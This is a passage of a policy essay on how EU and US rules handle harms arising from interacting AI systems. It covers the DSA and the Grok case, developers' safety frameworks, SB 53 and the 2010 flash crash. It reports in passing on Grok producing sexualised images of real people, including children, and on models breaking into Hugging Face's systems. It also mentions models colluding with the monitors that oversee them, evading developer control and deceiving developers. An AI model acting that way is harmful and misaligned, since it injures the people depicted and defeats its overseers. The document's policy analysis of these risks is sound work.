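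A defender of the Act could reply that no single report needs to contain the pattern if one authority receives all the information. The law partly provides for this. National authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, and the AI Office, which receives the reports on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Information on all three strands of the benefits case could therefore reach the same institution. The Commission's first stated aim for incident reporting is an early warning system that helps national authorities spot harmful patterns.

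Some evidence suggests that the AI Office examines incidents together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so it evidently can do so before a pattern emerges from formal reports.

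Officials can connect reports of the same incident only if companies file enough of them. Suppose three companies contribute to a harm and each has a 50% chance of recognising and reporting it. If those chances are independent, all three companies will report in only one incident in eight, but at least two will report in half of incidents. Two reports might be enough to prompt an official to ask about a third system. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, because whatever keeps one company from recognising the harm tends to keep the others from recognising it too.

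An official would also need a way to tell that separate reports concern the same event. Reports of a suspended benefit and a withdrawn overdraft might share only a date and a town, unless they identified the claimant or the systems involved. Someone would have to be responsible for comparing them. Under its heading on the Commission's role, the draft guidance has only a one-line note about informing other authorities and an alert system. Nugteren calls for guidance on when providers should investigate together, what they should share and how the AI Office should coordinate cross-border cases.

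The last requirement is the power to obtain information that the reports leave out. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order companies to keep data, explain their systems and give access to them, and can inspect their premises. The rules of procedure were still in draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* appeared. In the benefits case, these powers would not cover the credit scorer if it was built on another company's model, so the Office would depend on the financial supervisor for information about that half of the loop. The Omnibus also allows information that the Office collects under these powers to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so if the Office found a price loop that broke no rule in the Act, it might be unable to give its evidence to a competition authority.

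## The Digital Services Act and the Grok case

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to look for harm to society from their services, including from how people and companies use them. Company C's news agent uses a platform every time it posts about medicine prices. The DSA therefore requires the platform to examine a part of the medicine market that probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

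Hacker and colleagues think the DSA deals with systemic risk better than the AI Act, although the AI Act is newer. Under the DSA, a platform cannot dismiss a risk because less advanced platforms also pose it, and nobody has to show an effect on the EU market. The DSA also addresses harm that spreads from user to user, as a medicine scare does.

### What a very large platform must look for

The DSA gives no single definition of systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 requires every very large platform to identify, analyse and assess risks in four categories:

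- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The platform must consider risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service and "related systems", and from how people use the service. It must do so every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must examine factors including its content moderation, its advertising and the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, wants platforms to consider these factors together as well as separately.

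Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, with particular attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights. A platform might, for example, change its recommender or withdraw a feature. Under Article 37, independent auditors paid by the platform check every year whether it has met its duties. If they recommend changes, the platform has a month to report what it has done about them. Platforms must also publish their risk assessments and audits, though they can remove confidential parts. Outsiders can therefore compare these documents, but not the Model Reports that AI developers send to the AI Office.

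On 28 May 2026, the European Commission decided that the shopping platform Temu had failed to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risk of illegal products on its service. According to the European Board for Digital Services, this was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA's risk assessment rules. A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk inadequately.

But the Temu decision concerned one company's own marketplace. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published in November 2026, concerns one company's own recommender. In both cases, the assessment covers a single service.

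### Provisions that reach beyond one platform

Several other parts of the DSA have a broader scope and are stronger than anything comparable in the AI Act. Article 35 lists cooperation with other platforms among the mitigation measures. Article 45 lets the Commission invite very large platforms to draw up a code of conduct together when a significant systemic risk concerns several of them. The Commission can also invite smaller platforms, public authorities and civil society groups. The code can contain specific commitments and regular reporting.

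The Code of Conduct on Disinformation, part of the DSA framework since 1 July 2025, shows how providers can search together for harms that cross their services. Its signatories, which include very large platforms, commit to share information about influence operations that run across several services. For instance, an operation might create fake accounts on one platform and use them to promote false articles on another. Because the platforms share information, neither has to find the whole pattern alone. Auditors check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they have made.

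However, the code is voluntary, and X, then called Twitter, left the previous code in 2023. The code also covers a harm that was already well known. Investigators can look for shared accounts, payments or slogans in an influence operation because someone organises it. In the medicine scare, which no one organised, the three companies may have nothing in common except that their systems respond to each other.

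Article 40 can help with harms that nobody has noticed yet. It lets officially vetted researchers request unpublished data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. A team could request data from two platforms and check whether a surge on one regularly follows a surge on the other. This would do much to solve the problem of split logs, at least between very large platforms.

Article 40 research depends on researchers choosing to study the right question and on platforms cooperating. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included giving researchers too little access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The European Board for Digital Services still expects most of the benefit of this research to come in future editions of its report.

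### What the Board's reports contain

Article 35(2) requires a public body, the Board, to work with the Commission every year to identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks across platforms, and to set out best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025 and its second on 1 July 2026.

Both reports mostly summarise what others have found. The second draws on risk assessments from 23 very large platforms and two search engines, along with audits, research and submissions from civil society organisations (CSOs). For each of the four categories of risk, it describes what "some providers" or "some CSOs" have said. It does not judge whether any platform has complied with the law. It also does not single out any mitigation as good practice, because the Board considers the DSA to be at too early a stage for that.

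Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, similarly criticises the first report for not examining which risks were more common on which services or in which countries, even though the DSA requires an assessment of how prominent and recurrent they are. Watolla also complains that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and left out foreseeable ones. That complaint looks mistaken, because in the sentence Watolla quotes to support it, the Board says that the report does not present an overview of risks that have materialised.

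Comparing platforms properly would be difficult because they measure risk differently. Watolla found that Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest rated illegal content as a medium risk before any safeguards. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 and hate speech in tier 4. These ratings make it hard to tell which platform has the bigger problem, let alone whether one platform is making another's problem worse.

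The second report includes a few examples of harm that crosses platforms. Amazon describes brokers who use social media and messaging services to recruit people to write fake reviews for its shop. Facebook describes offenders who move conversations to other services and later return through new accounts. The report presents these as observations by individual platforms and does not cover how the services affect each other. A German federation of women's counselling centres told the Board that platforms often analyse abuse only within their own boundaries, while abusers use digital technology to extend violence that is already happening elsewhere.

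A risk that recurs on many platforms is different from one that arises between them. For example, all 25 services could have fake accounts without any service affecting another. The Board could study both kinds without a change in the law, since a risk that several platforms create together can also be prominent and recurrent. So far, the Board has mainly catalogued risks that platforms have in common.

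### Grok on X

The Grok case tested these rules when an AI model and a very large platform together caused large-scale harm. According to IT-Online, the provider of X developed the Grok chatbot and has been integrating it into the platform since 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread.

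Users did this to children as well as adults. Citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on X.

On 19 September 2025, the European Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. On 26 January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into the deployment of Grok on X. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the main questions are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, and whether it carried out a separate risk assessment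 before launching Grok's functions and sent the report to the Commission.

On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation of X that it had opened in December 2023. EUbusiness' *EU orders probe into X over Grok sexual images* reports that the extension covers X's recommender systems, including a planned switch to one based on Grok. After that switch, the same family of models could both produce posts and determine who sees them.

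If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its global annual turnover, according to Euronews' *European Commission to open investigation into Elon Musk's X* (2026). But the investigation was still under way when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. The Commission does not appear to have published even preliminary findings about Grok.

X had published three yearly risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34. Either way, X should have included Grok, though it might argue that Grok is a separate service. The yearly audits evidently did not lead X to add it. One of the reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

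The Commission's eventual decision could matter well beyond X, because the value of a risk assessment depends on which systems it includes. If a platform can leave out a chatbot from its own corporate group, it will find it even easier to leave out an agent that another company connects to its service. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related system" clearly and to stop platforms from excluding integrated services at will. A broad definition could also bring some outside agents into the assessment.

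### How far Grok is an interaction harm

Hacker and colleagues call Grok a nearly perfect example of the risk that arises when a company builds AI into a platform. It is a weaker example of an interaction harm, because Grok complied with requests to undress people in photographs, which is a fault in one system. An ordinary safety test of Grok without the platform would have found it.

Other parts of the harm did depend on the combination. Because Grok replied in public, each request humiliated the victim in front of an audience and showed other users what they could ask for. If a recommender ranks posts with many replies higher, it may spread such images further and prompt more requests and more images. Testing the image editor alone would not measure this cycle, and neither would testing the recommender on ordinary posts.

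### One assessment for two laws

A platform with a built-in AI model may come under both the DSA and the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Recital 118 of the AI Act, which guides interpretation of the law but creates no duty of its own, is meant to avoid duplicate work. Models built into very large platforms already fall under the DSA's risk management rules, so under the recital the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to have been met, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

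The presumption makes sense if the platform's assessment actually covers the model. X's reports left Grok out, yet the recital does not clearly make the presumption depend on the quality of the platform's report. The recital also does not specify who must identify an uncovered risk to displace the presumption. Its phrase "in such models" poorly fits a risk that comes from combining a model with a recommender.

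Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can work only if companies assess the platform and the model together. They propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" in three parts, which could be applied to Grok as follows:

1. **Reassess the platform's risks with the AI included.** X would examine how an image editor open to its users changes the amount of illegal content on the platform and the speed at which it spreads.
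2. **Reassess the model's risks on the platform.** Grok's developers would test what it does when strangers send it photographs of other people and it answers in public, rather than in a private chat.
3. **Look for risks that neither assessment would find alone.** The company would run the image editor and the recommender together and measure whether popular images lead to more requests.

The third part is a duty to look for interaction harms, which would also affect what remedies are needed. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a biased model. Better training data and output filters may be enough when the model runs alone. On a platform, the company may also have to stop the recommender from concentrating biased outputs on vulnerable people, even if users then spend less time on the platform.

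The main objection is cost. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge other scholars' concern that overlapping and contradictory assessments could hold back innovation. But a joint assessment could replace two separate ones, and a company that owns both systems already has the data for it. In the Grok case, the same group could have changed the model, the button that sends requests to it, the public replies and the recommender. It could also have switched off the whole feature while it investigated.

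### When the model and the platform belong to strangers

The Commission's task was also easier than it would be in most cross-provider cases, because the provider of X developed Grok as well. If the model and the platform had separate owners, the outcome would depend on how the model reached the platform.

If X had licensed the image editor from an unrelated company, Article 34 would still apply, because X would have made the editor part of its own service. X could demand test results in the contract and choose another supplier if it did not get them. The combined assessment would be harder than within one corporate group but still feasible.

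Now suppose users make the images in a separate app and upload them to X. X must still assess the risk of such images spreading, and it can detect them, delete them and refuse advertisements for the app, but it cannot change the app or inspect its model. The app's developer has no duty under Article 34 unless its own service is a very large platform, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not apply to it if it built on a small image model. X would not see how people made the images, and the developer would not see where users posted them.

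The EU has closed this gap by banning AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. It works without anyone investigating how an app and a platform interact. But lawmakers could write it only because the harm was already notorious, and it does not require anyone to look for the next such harm. Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones.

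The DSA can also push a platform to work with outside organizations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. A typical scam starts with an advertisement on Meta's service, continues on a fraudulent website and ends with a payment. The Commission suggests that Meta could exchange warning signs with trusted third parties, including banks, before people lose money.

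This is a promising model for interaction harms because it combines evidence from different stages of the same harm. The findings are preliminary, though, and Meta can still contest them. The Commission can direct Meta under the DSA, but that law does not require the banks to share anything in return. Like influence operations, the scams also have someone running them, so Meta and the banks would know roughly what to look for.

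### The platform in the medicine market

C's news agent posts on a platform that belongs to a fourth company. Under Article 34, that company must consider any foreseeable negative effect of its service on public health, and C's posts are a use of the service. The European Board for Digital Services already lists content that may cause panic and hoarding as a risk to public security, and it also mentions low-quality health news during emergencies. A risk assessment that ignored medicine scares altogether would be hard to defend.

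C's posts are true, so the platform might miss the scare even if it assesses health misinformation carefully. Most of the health risks in the Board's report involve false claims, dangerous products or scams, and the platform will probably search for those. An accurate post about a price rise breaks no rule and would pass a fact-check.

Yet the platform could stop the scare from growing. C's figure of 1.1 depends partly on how many people see the posts, which the platform's recommender determines. If the recommender showed the posts to 10% fewer people, and alarm fell in proportion, the figure would drop to 0.99. The product for the whole loop would then be 0.8 × 1.2 × 0.99 = 0.95, and a scare that began at 10% above normal would fade to about 6% after ten rounds instead of growing to 17%. The platform could do this with a general limit on automated posts about shortages, without knowing about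 A or B.

Such a limit would also hide accurate news from people who need the medicine, and Article 35 requires the platform to take freedom of expression into account. Evidence that the posts were feeding a loop would help the platform justify the limit. The platform would have data showing that posts about prices led to alarm, but none on how alarm led to orders or how orders led to higher prices.

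Researchers might do better if the medicine were sold through a very large online marketplace. The marketplace would have data on orders and prices, and the platform would have data on posts and users' reactions. A vetted team could request both datasets under Article 40 and reconstruct the entire loop, much as economists reconstructed German petrol prices. If households ordered directly from pharmacies' websites, Article 40 would not cover the orders or prices.

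If the Commission suspects that the platform has broken the DSA, it can also request information from other businesses that may know about the suspected breach, which could include A, B and C. In a crisis that seriously threatens public health, Article 36 allows the Commission, on the Board's recommendation, to require one or more very large platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat. These powers could bring the evidence together, but only once the Commission suspected a breach or the scare had become a crisis.

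Even then, the Commission could use the DSA to make the platform change its recommender but not to make A or B change their agents. That might be different if an agent were part of a service with its own duties under Article 34. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function as a very large service. If A's shopping agent belonged to a service with that designation, A would also have to assess the service's effects on public health, but A and the platform would still each assess only their own service.

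## Developers' safety frameworks and US state laws

AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy for testing their own models against danger thresholds and acting when a model crosses one. Several US states have since turned parts of this practice into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anything missing from the frameworks could therefore easily be missing from the laws too.

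### What the frameworks assess

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. But its *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still applied the existing thresholds.

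| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | All its released models and some internal ones, in a report every three to six months | Each new frontier model, and any agent or update that might cross a threshold | Each new frontier model before its first outside release, and later versions that are much more capable |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
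| What triggers action | A model's capabilities, or how heavily people rely on it | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" capability requires them during development | Test results that show a model at or near a listed capability level |
| Role of competitors' models | Comparison of risks and safeguards | Comparison of risks and safeguards | Comparison of capabilities and safeguards |

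Anthropic's unit of assessment is the broadest. Each of its Risk Reports covers the company's "models and actions" and must include an overall judgement as well as one for each danger. A harm caused by two Claude models acting on each other would fit into such a report. If a Claude agent and a Gemini agent caused the harm together, Anthropic could discuss Claude's part in it, but its policy does not require the company to test the two together.

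Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk. The company reasons that such a model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to a severe harm. Like the capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, this approach suits biological weapons better than the medicine scare. The company commits to keep assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk, so it could add interactions between systems. It also mentions that automated AI research could worsen "structural risks", a term researchers use for harms that come from the combined actions of many people, companies or systems.

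OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe enough to cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to repair it.

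The medicine scare would probably not meet most of these criteria. It builds up over many rounds, and simple pricing bots produced a similar spiral in 2011. The hardest criterion is probably measurability, since OpenAI tests what one model can do, while the scare depends on how three products respond to each other. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, and added that many of its challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Most interaction harms arguably need such solutions too.

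A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), covers more risks. OpenAI published it on 28 May to explain how it complies with laws such as SB 53 and with the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers the four risks that the Code specifies but does not mention interactions with other AI systems, which the Code lists as a source of risk. This is a public summary, so the full version may cover more.

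One passage in the *Preparedness Framework* does concern AI systems acting together. OpenAI studies whether a model might undermine its safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee it. Such collusion is an interaction harm, but it occurs within a system that OpenAI controls and can test as a whole.

Thresholds for single models can have large effects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the model. It also kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until they could meet stricter security rules. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Given the resources it put into a danger its framework lists, OpenAI could presumably study interactions between AI systems as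 well, but nothing in the framework triggers that work.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both state that they address risks outside their frameworks through other policies and research, so their staff may well study interactions between agents. But a company can stop optional research without breaking any commitment in its framework.

### Competitors' releases and marginal risk

All three frameworks have clauses about other developers, but these clauses do not require a company to look for interaction harms. Most of them concern marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If a rival has released a model that can help people build weapons, withholding a similar model may do little to reduce the danger.

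OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether the danger that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, it considers the added risk from its own model likely to be low.

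Anthropic ties its plans more closely to what competitors do. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, and the risk from the industry is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors.

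Anthropic explains the change by arguing that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The policy is about the total danger from many developers' models, each of which could be dangerous alone, so this is not a case for an ecosystem-level assessment, which would cover a population of interacting systems from many companies. An analyst could estimate the total danger by assessing every model and combining the results. That method would not work for the medicine market, where A, B and C would all report that their systems were safe.

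Marginal risk can make each company look harmless when a harm comes from interactions between systems. If A withdrew its shopping agents, its customers would probably switch to another company's agents. If those reacted to alarm as strongly as A's, the loop would grow exactly as before, so A could conclude that its product adds no risk. B and C could reason the same way, and each company would be right about the effect of withdrawing on its own.

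### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer might notice what a company has missed. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment publicly on the quality of its evidence, reasoning and redactions.

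The most informative example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

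METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers access to confidential material. It also suggests that someone trying to piece together an interaction harm from several companies' public reports would have too little information and might be too optimistic.

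As its title indicates, METR's review covered only the Risk Report's section on misalignment, not those on automated research or on chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is about whether one company's models, Anthropic's, might sabotage important work. An earlier review, METR (2026), was narrower still and examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Neither review was meant to establish what happens when agents built on Claude deal with agents built on other companies' models, and even a perfect result would have left that unknown.

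For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of misalignment in the AI agents they use internally. The pilot shows that competitors will sometimes give the same outside organization the kind of access that a joint test would need. But the pilot assessed the risk that a developer's internal agents might escape its control, so METR did not need to study how one developer's agents affect another's.

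### How SB 53 chooses who must act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The EU AI Act's full duties for general-purpose models apply to a provider because of a particular model, while SB 53's duties depend on both the model and the company. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the demanding duties apply to it.

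A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can break the law by ignoring its own framework, which makes the companies' voluntary promises considerably stronger.

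This design changes who must act more than what they must assess. Developers use the framework's thresholds to determine whether "a frontier model" has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so they still examine their models for dangerous abilities. The revenue test also doesn't extend the law to companies that build products on those models. In the medicine market, A could earn billions of dollars from its shopping agents and still have no duty under SB 53, because it has never trained a frontier model.

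### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". OpenAI uses the same figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, though its summary mentions only deaths and leaves out serious injuries. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

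- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion protects a developer only if its model played no material part, so interaction harms are not exempt merely because another company's software was involved.

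SB 53 therefore covers some interaction harms. Suppose that agents built on two developers' frontier models, working together unsupervised, break into a power company's network and cause $2 billion in damage. If both models materially contributed, this is the kind of harm the law covers for both developers, and neither can use the other's involvement as an excuse. If such an attack was foreseeable, a framework that ignored it would be open to criticism. But the law does not require either developer to test its model with the other's.

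The word "materially" is hard to apply to a loop. Setting aside whether SB 53 covers a medicine shortage, suppose that A is one of 100 identical companies whose shopping agents together have the original figure of 0.8. If only A's agents stopped reacting to alarm, the combined figure would fall from 0.8 to 0.792, and the product for the loop would fall from 1.056 to 1.045. After a day, alarm would be about 29% above normal instead of 37%. A could truthfully argue that the scare would have grown even without its agents, and the Attorney General could truthfully reply that it would have been a good deal smaller.

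The single-incident requirement is also hard to apply to harms that are spread out. An explosion or a cyberattack usually has a clear beginning and end, but a shortage may harm a few patients in each of many towns over several weeks. If 60 people became seriously ill, lawyers could argue about whether there was one incident with 60 victims or dozens of incidents with one or two victims each. Harms that build up through many small exchanges between systems will often raise this question.

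### What the states receive

Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

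A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (its parameters). The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An interaction between several companies' products counts only if it leads to one of these events.

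California gives the Office the job of bringing incident reports together, so it can see evidence from more than one company. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a hospital or a researcher does not have to wait for a developer to notice. From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

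But the Office could meet its duty by publishing how many incidents of each kind it had reviewed, without checking whether two developers had described different parts of the same event. Anonymisation also makes this hard for anyone outside the Office to check. The law allows the Office to pass incident reports to the federal government or other state agencies, but does not require it to.

New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The shorter deadline may help investigators find evidence before companies update their systems, but each developer still reports on its own models.

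Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find that a developer has neglected a danger in its own framework. If the framework does not mention interactions with other companies' systems, the auditor has less reason to look for them.

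The federal government has chosen a similar design. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These standards could still cover interactions between systems. An auditor hired by several companies would see more than any one of them, but confidentiality terms would probably prevent it from using one client's secrets to assess another.

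### The case for assessing one developer at a time

The best defence of these rules is that a company can answer only for what it controls. Anthropic can retrain Claude, restrict who uses it or withdraw it, but it cannot change Gemini or see the instructions in another company's pricing agent. A law that punished Anthropic for failing to predict every encounter between Claude and other systems would partly punish it for other companies' secrecy. Anthropic makes a similar point about safety in general when it says it cannot commit alone to the standards it recommends for the whole industry.

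However, control over a risk matters more for a duty to reduce it than for a duty to identify it. Companies often study dangers they cannot remove. The frameworks already involve such research, because a company must learn about competitors' models and safeguards to judge its own marginal risk. A developer that can compare its model with a rival's could also run the two together, even if it could not test every product built on them.

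The frameworks' defenders can also argue that the gravest dangers should come first. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Few plausible interaction harms in shopping or advertising would be nearly as severe, and experts who can assess such grave dangers are scarce. METR's review strengthens this argument, because if the evidence for one company's claim about one danger is still far from adequate, assessing thousands of possible interactions as well could spread the same experts too thinly.

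Weakening the present assessments to cover everything would be a mistake. But looking for interaction harms takes partly different skills, since economists and specialists in market data would be more useful than experts on viruses. The severity of these harms is also hard to rank before anyone has looked for them. Interactions between agents that manage money or electricity could do far more damage than a shortage of one medicine, but assessments under a framework that lists only single-model dangers will not show how likely that is.

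### The medicine market in California

Suppose A, B and C operate in California and their agents run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The scare crosses none of the thresholds in the three developers' frameworks. Claude helps households order medicine, which is neither sabotage nor automated research. OpenAI's model adjusts prices, which involves no weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement. Gemini writes accurate posts about those prices, so its work would be hard to describe as harmful manipulation. Each developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release its model.

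Suppose the shortage leaves 60 people seriously ill, which is above SB 53's threshold of 50 but far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The shortage would still not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if each model materially contributed and everyone agreed that it was a single incident, because none of the models helped make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or evaded control, and raising a price because demand has risen is not theft or extortion.

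The developers would have nothing to report to the Office of Emergency Services. Companies A, B and C would have no duty to report, because they are not frontier developers. A pharmacist who suspected the agents could report through the public channel, but the Office could reasonably reply that a medicine shortage is not a critical safety incident. Even if the Office kept the pharmacist's report, it would have none from the three companies to compare it with.

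## Two precedents: trading algorithms and pesticide mixtures

The rules covered so far mostly have each company assess its own product. US regulators of share trading and pesticides once worked in much the same way, firm by firm or chemical by chemical, and they missed the combined effects. In both fields, a public body is now responsible for examining those effects. A crash forced the change in share trading, and Congress ordered it for pesticides in 1996.

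### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) puts the fall at around 9%.

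Two federal agencies investigated the crash together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The agencies' joint report came out almost five months after the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The two accounts are not independent, because the agencies based part of their report on an early version of this paper.

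The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against a fall in price, so it set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the selling went.

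| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in an already nervous market |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, as prices fall |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices soon begin to recover |
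| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| By 3:08 | Most prices are close to where they started |

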